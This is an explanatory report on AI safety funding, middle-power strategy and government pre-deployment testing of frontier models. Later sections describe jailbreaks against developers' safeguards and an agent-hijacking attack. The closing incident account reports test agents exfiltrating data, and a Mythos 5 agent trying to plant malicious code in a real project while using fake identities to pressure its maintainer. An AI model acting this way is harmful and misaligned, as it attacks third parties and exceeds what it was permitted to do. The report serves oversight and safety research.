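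Dalrymple then cancelled the second strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon do much of what the specialised ones were for. He already thought he would probably select no team. When he mentioned this, ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop immediately, and in a call soon afterwards its chief executive agreed to stop.

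ARIA moved the £18 million to the proof tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives a second reason for changing the programme: countries had become less likely to agree on using a gatekeeper in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall whose code is proven secure, which could protect water systems and air traffic control.

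A grant panel would probably not have reversed itself this quickly. If Dalrymple was right about commercial models, ARIA avoided spending £18 million on something companies were about to provide anyway. The drawbacks are that a great deal depends on one director's judgement and that teams lost the work they had put into their bids.

The new version also helps the developers. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the underlying problem, but a proof has to cover every case, so proof-checking is a much more reliable training signal. ARIA will publish the tools freely, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train on them, which he called a win for both sides. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might object that public safety money is helping to train stronger models.

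### Computing power and model access

Researchers can also receive computing time rather than money. Training a model or running thousands of experiments on one takes specialised chips, and techUK's *UK Government launches 'AI for Science Strategy'* describes how Britain allocates time on its public supercomputers. Awards range from 10,000 chip-hours (a hundred chips for about four days) to 1.4 million (a thousand chips for about two months). Researchers who receive this time don't have to depend on a company for it, but AI safety isn't among the strategy's priority fields, which are materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology.

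A developer can offer researchers access to its own models, which public supercomputers can't provide. The largest such offer so far is to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will both give the lab "trusted access" to relevant models in addition to the credits, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That access may be more useful to biologists than the credits, because the public versions of these models refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens.

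A company can grant access as soon as it has vetted the users, but it can also withdraw that access, and it decides which models to include. Credits can't pay salaries, and they encourage researchers to build their methods around the donor's products. The conflict of interest is greater than in the Alignment Project, because the companies may supply more of the lab's resources than the government does. People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the lab on the company's behalf in Reid's report.

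### Smaller grants, and other countries' programmes

The Alignment Project was UK AISI's third grant scheme. The first, for systemic safety, funds research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets come to rely on AI. The second, the Challenge Fund, mainly covers misuse, cyber-attacks and the safeguards against them.

| UK AISI scheme | Size of each grant | Total | Projects in first round |
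|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 | £8.5 million | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Over £27 million | 60 |

The systemic safety figures are the least certain, because they come from a grant-finding website, Granted. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026), published on that site, puts the first round at about £4 million. That is exactly twenty times the maximum grant, so it may be a ceiling rather than the amount UK AISI paid out.

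UK AISI planned to decide on each Challenge Fund application within about ten weeks of its submission (*Grants*). It also asked for research that would not happen without the money. That is a sensible test for any public grant, though applicants have an obvious reason to claim they pass it.

Canada leaves much of this work to an established research charity, CIFAR. When the government launched its safety institute in 2024, it gave CIFAR the projects that scientists propose and the National Research Council those that the government directs. Ministers therefore have less say over the CIFAR projects, and the safety institute did not have to learn to run a grant competition. CIFAR also backs the Alignment Project, so some Canadian support reaches researchers through a British call for proposals.

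In the United States, the National Science Foundation's programme on the safety of learning systems uses academic reviewers to choose between proposals. This gives researchers much freedom, but it tends to be slow, and grant recipients get no special access to unreleased models. DARPA works more like ARIA. Its HACMS programme showed about a decade ago that software with mathematical proofs behind it could resist hackers, and Dalrymple cited it as the precedent for his firewall. By November 2025 ARIA had chosen Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, as its next chief executive. HACMS also shows how long this kind of research can take to bring benefits, since ARIA is still working out how to produce such software cheaply.

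Horizon Europe usually funds partnerships between organisations in at least three countries. This suits long projects that need several laboratories, such as building shared tests in many languages, but is poorly suited to studying a model that its developer may replace within months.

### What has the money produced so far?

The Alignment Project helped fund at least one paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which also acknowledges a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. OpenAI, one of the project's funders, had published its own research on using midtraining for alignment six months earlier. So at least one grant has paid outsiders to probe a method that a funder is developing, which is mildly reassuring about conflicts of interest. Because Coefficient Giving also supported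 the paper, it is hard to say whether the work needed the British money.

The project has also attracted private money, but its announcements don't show how much of that was new to the field. OpenAI, for example, might have given its $7.5 million to independent researchers by another route. The sums are still large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times that, although its grants cover more than one year and include money from other philanthropists.

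UK AISI, the government and OpenAI offered no evaluation of value for money when they announced the awards, and could hardly have offered one before most of the work had begun. Some projects may run into 2028. Each team must submit a final report on its findings and impact, which the Alignment Project's own staff will review. That review will show whether researchers did what they promised, but not whether the same money would have achieved more at another funder or in UK AISI's own testing teams. An outside reviewer could start with the systemic safety grants, since those teams were already at work by spring 2025.

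In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August UK AISI was telling applicants that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. The government has also not said how much of the extra £120 million it promised in October will go to outside researchers.

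### Is money the tightest limit?

A shortage of money may well be limiting academic theory research. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, and funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. OpenAI said its grant would pay for more vetted projects, which also implies that good proposals were waiting for money. UK AISI presumably rejected some of the 41 on quality, so £18 million is an upper estimate of the extra money it could have usefully spent.

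State institutes are probably shorter of staff than of money. Every shortlisted team in the Alignment Project needed a research sponsor for about four weeks, so UK AISI's researchers had more than 100 proposals to work on at once. This could explain the missing second round better than a shortage of funds, but this is a guess.

OpenAI argues that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders often find such work difficult. It sees outsiders' strengths as theory and ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, since it leaves the study of its models largely to OpenAI, but the point about resources is hard to dispute. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets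 out $800 million of AI security funding*. The whole Alignment Project comes to about 0.3% of that. Even a bigger grant would not help a researcher who needs to look inside an unreleased model if the developer refuses access.

UK AISI should arguably leave grants to others, because its access to models is rare, whereas plenty of organisations can run a competition. Improving other people's budgets takes its researchers' time away from testing, and raising money from developers complicates judging their products. UKRI has far more money and has been awarding grants for much longer. OpenAI called UK AISI "experienced with running research funding programs", but the institute's first scheme was still under way in spring 2025.

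The counterargument is that a general research funder might not recognise a good alignment proposal. UK AISI's scientists know which questions come up when they test real models, and researchers from 42 countries applied partly because of the help those scientists could give. UK AISI could keep most of that advantage without managing the money. It could write the questions and advise the winners, while UKRI ran the competition and signed the contracts. Canada's arrangement with CIFAR is already fairly close to this, and UKRI already backs the Alignment Project.

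## Why specialise instead of building frontier models?

A government that hosts no frontier developer can try to create one, or it can specialise in something cheaper. The case for specialising in testing, rule-making or verification has four premises:

1. Building frontier models costs more than most states can pay.
2. Testing models, writing rules for them and verifying promises about them cost far less.
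3. Developers and great powers need credible outsiders to do this work.
4. That need gives the outsiders a say in decisions about AI.

Budgets mostly settle the claims about cost. The claims about need and influence are harder to check, but the argument for specialising depends on them, because a country can do cheap, useful work for years without changing anyone's decision.

### What each option costs

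Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That is about 8,700 times UK AISI's regular budget of £60 million (about $80 million) a year.

The $700 billion isn't all for frontier models, because the companies' data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. But if only 1% went to frontier models, that would still be $7 billion, or 87 times the institute's budget. Money wouldn't guarantee a lasting lead either. Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute expects any national frontier model to fall behind the leaders within months, and calls pursuing one "a distraction for most governments".

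Countries that cannot build frontier models alone might manage it together. Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcaster Tom Reed that allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Some of the money could come from military budgets. Bego (2026), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rising investment in AI with both civilian and military uses may help smaller countries catch up.

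The difficulty is getting governments to pay together. Brookings describes EU states competing over where to put the computers and whose company should lead. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI computing centres, and hoped to attract at least another €20 billion from investors. The full €30 billion is about 5% of what the five American companies may invest this year. So the first premise holds for almost any country acting alone, but applying it to a coalition means guessing whether governments will cooperate.

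Specialising is cheaper than building frontier models. A testing institute can manage with a small staff, and a parliament can pass a law without buying chips. But Leicht points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a country that regulates American developers uses up bargaining power it may need elsewhere, and that Washington may retaliate. The country might end up with worse terms in a trade negotiation, a loss that wouldn't appear in any AI budget.

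The low cost also makes a specialist easier to replace. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the contrasting example of ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. £60 million a year would be enough to start a testing institute but not a rival to ASML.

### What the history of "niche diplomacy" suggests

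Foreign ministries had a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Evans (2011), in *Middle Power Diplomacy*, described niche diplomacy as concentrating resources "in specific areas best able to generate returns worth having". Gareth Evans had been Australia's foreign minister until 1996, and he gave four conditions for success:

- **Opportunity.** Enough other countries must be ready to support the idea. Australia floated sanctions against Myanmar in the early 1990s and got nowhere.
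- **Capacity.** The country needs diplomats, money and stamina. Evans attributes much of the success of Australia's peace plan for Cambodia to sheer persistence.
- **Creativity.** Somebody has to think of a way past the impasse.
- **Credibility.** Others must believe that the country is not acting for a larger ally and that it practises what it preaches. Australia had opened its own economy before it pressed other countries on trade.

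Being smaller can even help a country lead an international initiative. According to Evans, the United States acknowledged that it needed someone less alarming to lead the final push for the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also thinks APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, would have struggled if either the United States or Japan had proposed it, because each might have suspected the other's motives.

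Evans was describing his own career, so his account may be generous. The political scientist Andrew Cooper made a more limited claim in *Niche Diplomacy* (1997). He argued that capable states other than the great powers had gained room to act on particular issues after the Cold War, but he did not deny that the great powers were still the main source of initiative.

A group of middle powers used this approach to create the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which came into force in 1999, but they couldn't make the strongest military power follow it. They drafted the treaty quickly and asked other countries to accept or reject it as it stood. According to a review of Ronald Behringer's *The Human Security Agenda*, the American government had been sympathetic but refused to sign, partly because of South Korea's security and partly because it disliked this way of negotiating. Similarly,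 when Chile refused in 2003 to support a United Nations vote authorising the invasion of Iraq, it denied the United States some legitimacy but didn't prevent the invasion.

Failures get less attention than successes. Saclag studied a rapid-reaction brigade that middle powers set up for United Nations operations and found that they had failed to make it work, although much of the literature assumed that such projects had succeeded. Accounts of AI institutes could easily overstate their success too, since the people who know most about the institutes often work there.

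The closest precedent for specialising in verification is NORSAR, a large array of seismic sensors in south-eastern Norway that could help verify a ban on nuclear tests. Norway and the United States agreed to build it in 1968. Lodgaard notes that the United States paid for it and was particularly interested in Soviet tests. Norway provided something a superpower needed, but NORSAR was useful to the Americans whether or not Norway had any say in their nuclear policy.

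Conditions for middle powers may also have got worse. Higgott (2026), who helped develop the academic theory of middle powers in the 1990s, now says the theory always exaggerated their public spirit. He thinks the United States has little patience for allies with alternative policies and expects their support instead. But he sees more freedom for countries willing to work with the United States on one issue and China on the next. In *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters*, the former minister Evans (2026) still expects middle powers to have an impact, mostly on individual issues, but calls it "romantic" to think they could shape the world order as great powers do.

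In these cases, specialising brought the most influence when a great power wanted the result but preferred someone else to lead, and much less when the great power opposed it.

### Do developers and great powers need an outsider?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the most developed argument that specialising in governance, evaluation or verification brings influence. Even someone with full access to a large model's internal numbers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. Trust therefore has to come from procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, which gives power to whoever runs them. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, so a technically skilled country with ties to both could do this for them.

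Tran's examples are weaker than the theory. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and industry groups adopted it as a template. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to push development and inclusion up the agenda. South Korea won exemptions from American export controls for its chipmakers' factories in China. Singapore's framework plausibly influenced other people's rules, but South Korea's bargaining power came from memory chips rather than certification. Neither Washington nor Beijing relied on another country's certificate for a frontier model in any of the three cases. Tran doesn't claim that a well-connected position leads directly to leverage.

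There is some reason to expect demand for verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research between rivals. But American and Chinese scientists could do that research together without a third country.

One difficulty with specialising in testing is that American developers can get independent checks at home, without involving a foreign government. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests what AI agents can do on their own, and the American government has US CAISI and the national laboratories.

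A foreign institute might be better at the job, as UK AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities suggests. But it could lose that advantage if Congress gave the American centre a larger budget and the White House did not interfere with it.

American bodies seem much less likely to replace outsiders in verification between the United States and China. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American agency's word about American models. It might not trust a British agency either, because British and American intelligence services cooperate closely. Evans's point about credibility therefore implies that different countries suit different jobs. Britain's closeness to American developers helps it test their models, but would probably make it less credible as a neutral inspector. Singapore might do better in that role.

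### Does being needed bring a say?

A country that specialises can be useful and still have no influence. Brookings makes this objection about Europe, arguing that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management", meaning that a country can set conditions on the foreign AI it uses and still depend on it. Brookings accepts, however, that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

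A specialist's bargaining power depends on what would happen if it withdrew. Chipmakers would have no other supplier if ASML stopped selling its machines, but OpenAI could still release its next model if UK AISI stopped testing. A developer can also end the arrangement itself, because developers usually give pre-deployment access voluntarily.

But people also change their minds because they learn something. A tester that finds a dangerous flaw may not need to threaten the developer, which has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. This influence is real, but it is probably strongest where a fix is cheap and both sides want it, and weakest where acting on a finding would delay a profitable model. So evidence that developers fix small flaws wouldn't show that an institute could stop a dangerous release.

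### Other reasons to specialise

Some of the reasons for specialising would survive even if no foreign developer ever listened.

One reason to specialise is to protect a country's own citizens. Leicht, who is sceptical about influence abroad, thinks AI misuse may hit middle powers first, because their people are rich enough to be attractive targets and their governments are less prepared. An institute that learns how well a new model can attack computer networks can warn hospitals and banks at home.

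Another reason to specialise is to supply a public good. Once an institute publishes a test, every other country can use it for free. The wide benefit is a reason for somebody to fund the test, but free access also tempts each country to leave the funding to others. Evans thinks such generosity makes other countries more willing to help with one's own problems and builds a reputation for principle that is useful in other negotiations. A country that wants to act as an honest broker would need that reputation.

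Governments also have a commercial reason to specialise, since they hope that expertise in testing will help create an assurance industry of companies that check AI systems for a fee. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada align their standards and certification. A company could then sell to a larger market, which might make its founders less likely to move to San Francisco.

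The size of such an industry depends on who will have to buy its services. Demand could be high if laws or insurers require independent checks, but it won't be if customers accept the developer's word. Any forecast of the market's size has to assume which of these will happen, so it is not evidence that the strategy has worked. Even a thriving industry might bring little influence over frontier models, because it could mostly check ordinary products for local customers. A government keen to export its certificates might also hesitate to admit that the checks behind them had missed something.

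### The rival strategies

Chatham House's paper on "sovereign AI", meaning national control over how a country develops and uses the technology, also recommends specialising, but it mostly means dominating part of the supply chain, with ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as examples. It cites Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, as a warning. The other options in the paper are to align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States, to pool resources as the EU does, or to mix suppliers as Japan does. The paper concedes in its conclusion that leadership in regulation and governance can raise a country's standing, which may help it get a hearing but is not the same as influence.

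Leicht's earlier strategy was also about supply. His essay on bottlenecks argued that as AI makes thinking cheaper, whatever still limits its use becomes more valuable. That might be chipmaking equipment, robots, industrial data or factories. He advised countries to find a sector outside AI that limits what AI can achieve in the physical world and matters in the contest between the United States and China. They should then use that strength to bargain for access to chips, models and protection. Germany, for example, could offer Washington industrial capacity that would make an American lead in AI worth more. At the time, he advised against trying to build frontier models, so his later $500 billion proposal was a considerable change.

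In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht added that the right strategy depends on what the great powers do. If they lock up their best models, a country has to be indispensable and good at keeping secrets. If they sell AI much as countries sell oil, a country mainly needs money to buy it. His *Import Imperatives* recommends combining several import deals with less advanced domestic systems, so that no single supplier can cut a country off.

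The research group Forethought proposes a larger bargain. The United States may need its allies to beat China, so those allies should offer help in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. Forethought admits that it would be hard to make sure the United States keeps its side.

Other writers think competing to use AI matters more than competing to build the best model. RUSI's commentary argues that models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* also describes deployment as the race that middle powers can still win. Brookings proposes concentrating on industrial AI for settings such as power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

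These strategies compete with safety specialisms less than they might seem. RUSI's deployment plan includes joint testing, with Canada building on UK AISI's expertise, because people are more likely to accept AI that somebody has checked. A safety institute's budget would also pay for little industrial policy. The strategies and specialisms compete mainly for ministers' attention, the government's best technical staff and the favours it can ask of Washington.

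Controlling a supply bottleneck gives a country a more powerful threat than testing does, but a country can't create a bottleneck just by deciding to. TSMC, for example, has been in business since 1987. Leicht also says that cutting off semiconductor supplies to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal", so a country might have enormous leverage in theory but be unwilling to use it.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

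Leicht has also written the fullest case against the hope that middle powers can influence frontier development. He criticises the part of the AI safety movement that treats middle-power governments as a way to influence the United States and China. He argues that a demanding condition for selling in Europe changes development everywhere, because developers can't realistically build a separate product for one market, and that this was arguably the intention of the EU's AI Act. This is his reply to defenders of the Act who might say that it only sets conditions for selling in Europe.

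Leicht first argues that outside pressure doesn't work. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act. He admires its code of practice on the most serious risks, but expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the American government for help. Some defenders value the Act mainly for making developers disclose more, but he doubts that it adds much to the disclosure California's Senate Bill 53 already requires.

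Leicht thinks treaties have even less chance, because the United Nations has no power over an issue when a great power objects. Such an objection would defeat both the campaign for international "red lines" on AI and the call to prohibit superintelligence. One proposal, from the campaign group ControlAI and the company Conjecture, involves middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht praises it for being honest about what real pressure would take, but he thinks governments could not be persuaded to adopt it, since any member of the coalition could gain a great deal by deserting the others.

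Leicht also expects outside pressure to weaken as AI becomes politically prominent. Rules that use the consumer market to change foreign companies' behaviour work best when officials can settle them quietly and companies adapt before opposition builds. He suggests this is how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded. But each new attempt meets resistance sooner, and AI now interests presidents and voters. The US government watches foreign regulation of its technology companies closely, and Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European rules either.

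Finally, Leicht argues that pressure provokes resistance. Opponents in the United States can dismiss a safety law as European, so passing one in the EU may make it harder to pass one there. Campaigners have said openly that they want foreign laws and treaties to constrain America, and Leicht thinks this has made even modest treaties harder to get. They also lose credibility at home, where a minister may not trust people who ask the country to use its influence for a global cause, or who hesitate to support European computing centres because these might add a competitor to the AI race.

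Leicht would move the movement's people and money to work that serves middle powers directly. That work could include developing defences against misuse, preparing economies for the loss of income to American AI companies, and reducing the risk that uneven access to AI starts a war. He concedes that these countries might one day affect frontier development if this made them strong enough.

The argument about enforcement is the most persuasive part, because it fits what the history of niche diplomacy suggests about projects that a great power opposes. The claim of a backlash has less support, because Leicht doesn't identify an American bill that failed because of its European associations, and the Trump administration might have opposed safety rules whatever campaigners in Brussels had done.

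### Replies to Leicht

One response, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, breaks the argument into its component claims. This is useful because a reader could agree that treaties won't bind the US government without agreeing that governments should stop trying to influence developers.

Leicht's essay reports other replies. Some safety advocates say the AI Act would have passed anyway and that they made it better. He doubts this, since they played a substantial part in passing it. Others say red lines will become useful once the public is alarmed, because governments will then want a framework that already exists. This directly challenges his view that political prominence will make leaders more protective of their own companies, since public attention could instead make them want rules they had previously ignored.

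Another reply is that preventing a catastrophe is in every country's national interest. Leicht answers that nobody has had much success persuading a government of this. Britain is at least a partial counterexample, since successive governments have kept UK AISI running. But they shifted its emphasis towards national security, which is close to the framing Leicht recommends.

His essay is also mainly about laws, treaties and threats. His argument applies less well to testing than to regulation, because a developer that invites an institute to test its model is not under the same pressure. Testing even supports the work on misuse that he wants middle powers to do. Someone could accept almost everything he says and still fund UK AISI, while expecting it to do more to protect Britain than to change what OpenAI does.

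### What each side predicts

Both sides can explain why a developer would fix a minor flaw or a government would sign a vague declaration. They disagree about what happens when a decision would require a significant sacrifice from a developer or great power. The sceptical predictions about testing, access and verification in the table below extend Leicht's reasoning to cases he does not discuss in detail.

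| Area | If specialising brings influence | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Findings sometimes make a developer delay a release or accept an expensive safeguard | Developers fix cheap flaws and release on schedule |
| Access to models | Countries with testing expertise keep access, or regain it sooner than others | The developer or its government decides, and expertise makes little difference |
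| Rules | Developers change their conduct outside the regulated market, and enforcement survives American pressure | Developers comply where it costs little, and regulators retreat when it costs more |
| Verification | The United States and China adopt an outsider's methods or accept its inspectors | They check each other directly, use their own agencies, or do without checks |
| Summits and reports | Governments change a law, a budget or a negotiating position because of them | Governments sign statements and carry on as before |
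| The trend over time | Influence holds up or grows as AI becomes more prominent | Influence shrinks, and American resistance to foreign rules hardens |

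## Does testing frontier models change what developers do?

Government testers have found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign a safeguard. Neither company mentions a delayed or cancelled release in its detailed accounts of this work. Testing therefore seems to influence how developers protect their models more than whether they release them. UK AISI is the best case to study because it has tested many models and both companies have described its work at some length.

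### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

UK AISI's access to unreleased models is voluntary, and an evaluation usually has six stages:

1. The developer agrees to give UK AISI access. By 2026 the institute had agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT.
2. The developer provides the model, often in several versions. One may have all its safeguards and another none, so testers can measure what the model is able to do before they try to get past its protections.
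3. UK AISI runs its tests.
4. It reports what it found to the developer in private, often while testing continues.
5. The developer decides whether to fix a flaw, strengthen a safeguard, delay the release or change nothing.
6. The developer may summarise the results in a system card, and UK AISI may publish a report of its own.

Outsiders usually know that a testing agreement exists and can read whatever the two sides publish at the end, but they see almost nothing in between and often don't know which models are being tested. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not name all the other models being tested, as The Indian Express reported. Results can also appear after a model's public release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes joint British and American tests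 of a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, but UK AISI did not announce the results until 18 December.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's main kinds of test. Automated question sets are quick and cover many subjects, and another AI model marks the answers using a guide that experts wrote. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of data hidden in a practice computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model. Human studies measure how much the model adds by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

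UK AISI was piloting three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results led to manual tests that took another week or two, and the deepest studies lasted several weeks more. Testing a model at all three levels would take a month or longer, a long time for a company about to launch a product. UK AISI called this system an ideal it was still working towards, so current practice may differ. It also said that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

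### Which findings led to a change?

The best evidence comes from two accounts developers published on 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Most of the findings they describe are jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests.

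| Tester | Finding | What the developer changed | Who reports it | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors for biological misuse | Improved the monitors and measured them against these attacks | OpenAI | Unclear: others were testing too, but UK AISI had unusual access |
| UK AISI | Product settings that let harmful content avoid OpenAI's moderation | Corrected the settings | OpenAI | Probably, though perhaps later |
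| US CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI | Less likely: the attack was hard to find |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Misleading labels that got requests past Anthropic's filters | Patched the filters | Anthropic | Probably: the trick was fairly simple |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Restructured its safeguards | Anthropic | Unclear: a patch would have been cheaper |

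Anthropic's redesign is the strongest case for influence. After testers showed it one attack, the company changed the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, when it could have blocked only that one. A redesign presumably takes much more engineering time than a patch, so this goes beyond the quick fixes a sceptic would predict. Anthropic didn't say what the work cost or whether it delayed anything.

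According to OpenAI, UK AISI began attacking prototypes of the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end it could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that triggered many warnings, which would probably cause a real attacker to lose their account before finishing.

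Both companies have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, and there is little independent evidence to check their accounts against. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the collaboration but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. NIST attributed the improvements to US CAISI's research, which it said was done in partnership with UK AISI. Anthropic mostly credits "government red-teamers" without saying which government employed them. If each institute claimed the redesign as its own success, the same influence would be counted twice, as can also happen with budgets.

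The companies might also have found some of these flaws without government help. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic runs public schemes that reward people for reporting flaws. UK AISI's testers had advantages a criminal would lack, since they could read the monitoring model's reasoning and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI said some of the failures the testers found would have been much harder for a real attacker to reach.

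The ChatGPT Agent case is better evidence that government testers can add to developers' own testing. US CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker. Its team, which included specialists in both ordinary cyber security and AI agents, then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The centre seems to have found the attack after OpenAI released the product, so the company's own checks presumably missed it.

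Developers' own tests seem to matter more for decisions about release. In 2026, OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability, a conclusion it attributed to its own investigation. Under the company's rules, that level requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. Test results can therefore change how a company handles a model, but in this case OpenAI had set the threshold, run the investigation and chosen the response.

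British official figures don't establish how much UK AISI changes what developers do. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 mostly describes the institute's output, such as models tested, agreements signed and a report on AI trends. It places the institute under the goal of "technology you can trust", and the only indicator it lists for that goal is the share of adults who have come across potentially harmful material online. That share probably doesn't depend on whether developers such as OpenAI fix flaws.

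The institute's own totals also need some care. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and he cited 62,000 from an exercise with the security company Grey Swan. Raconteur gave a similar total for 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models. If both figures come from the same exercise, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and many of the successes must have exploited the same weaknesses, so developers had fewer than 62,000 separate problems to fix.

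### What did the main tests of 2026 find?

Some of UK AISI's most important recent work measures what models can do, rather than how well their safeguards hold. One example is its use of cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which an AI agent attempts a whole attack. This is harder than solving a single puzzle because the agent has to complete many steps in order. In spring 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on these simulations. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish.

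The exact success rates are less certain. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported that Mythos completed an attack on a simulated company network in about six out of ten attempts, up from three in April, and that GPT-5.5 managed three. Tech Jack Solutions could not open UK AISI's own page to check these numbers. If each model had only ten attempts, the gap could also be partly luck, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests.

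These results probably helped the British government more than they changed the models. UK AISI shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use the same abilities. A developer can't remove a model's general hacking ability the way it would patch a hole in a filter, because that would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. It has to restrict access to the model, add safeguards or hold it back, all of which are more burdensome than a patch.

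In July UK AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Later in July a joint assessment with US CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models. Findings about a model that people have already downloaded come too late to change its release. But hospitals and banks can use them to estimate roughly how long they have before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

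In simulations for a September test, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had evidence that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. These claims can both be true, because UK AISI looked at one kind of behaviour while OpenAI was summarising many. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have missed an important exception.

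UK AISI published this result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may have seen the result earlier, but the public got the warning only after the launch. The published finding alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything in response.

### The test that reached real people

One of UK AISI's evaluations went wrong in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Researchers were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. To see the most the models could do, they allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

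Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that researchers later found came from one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

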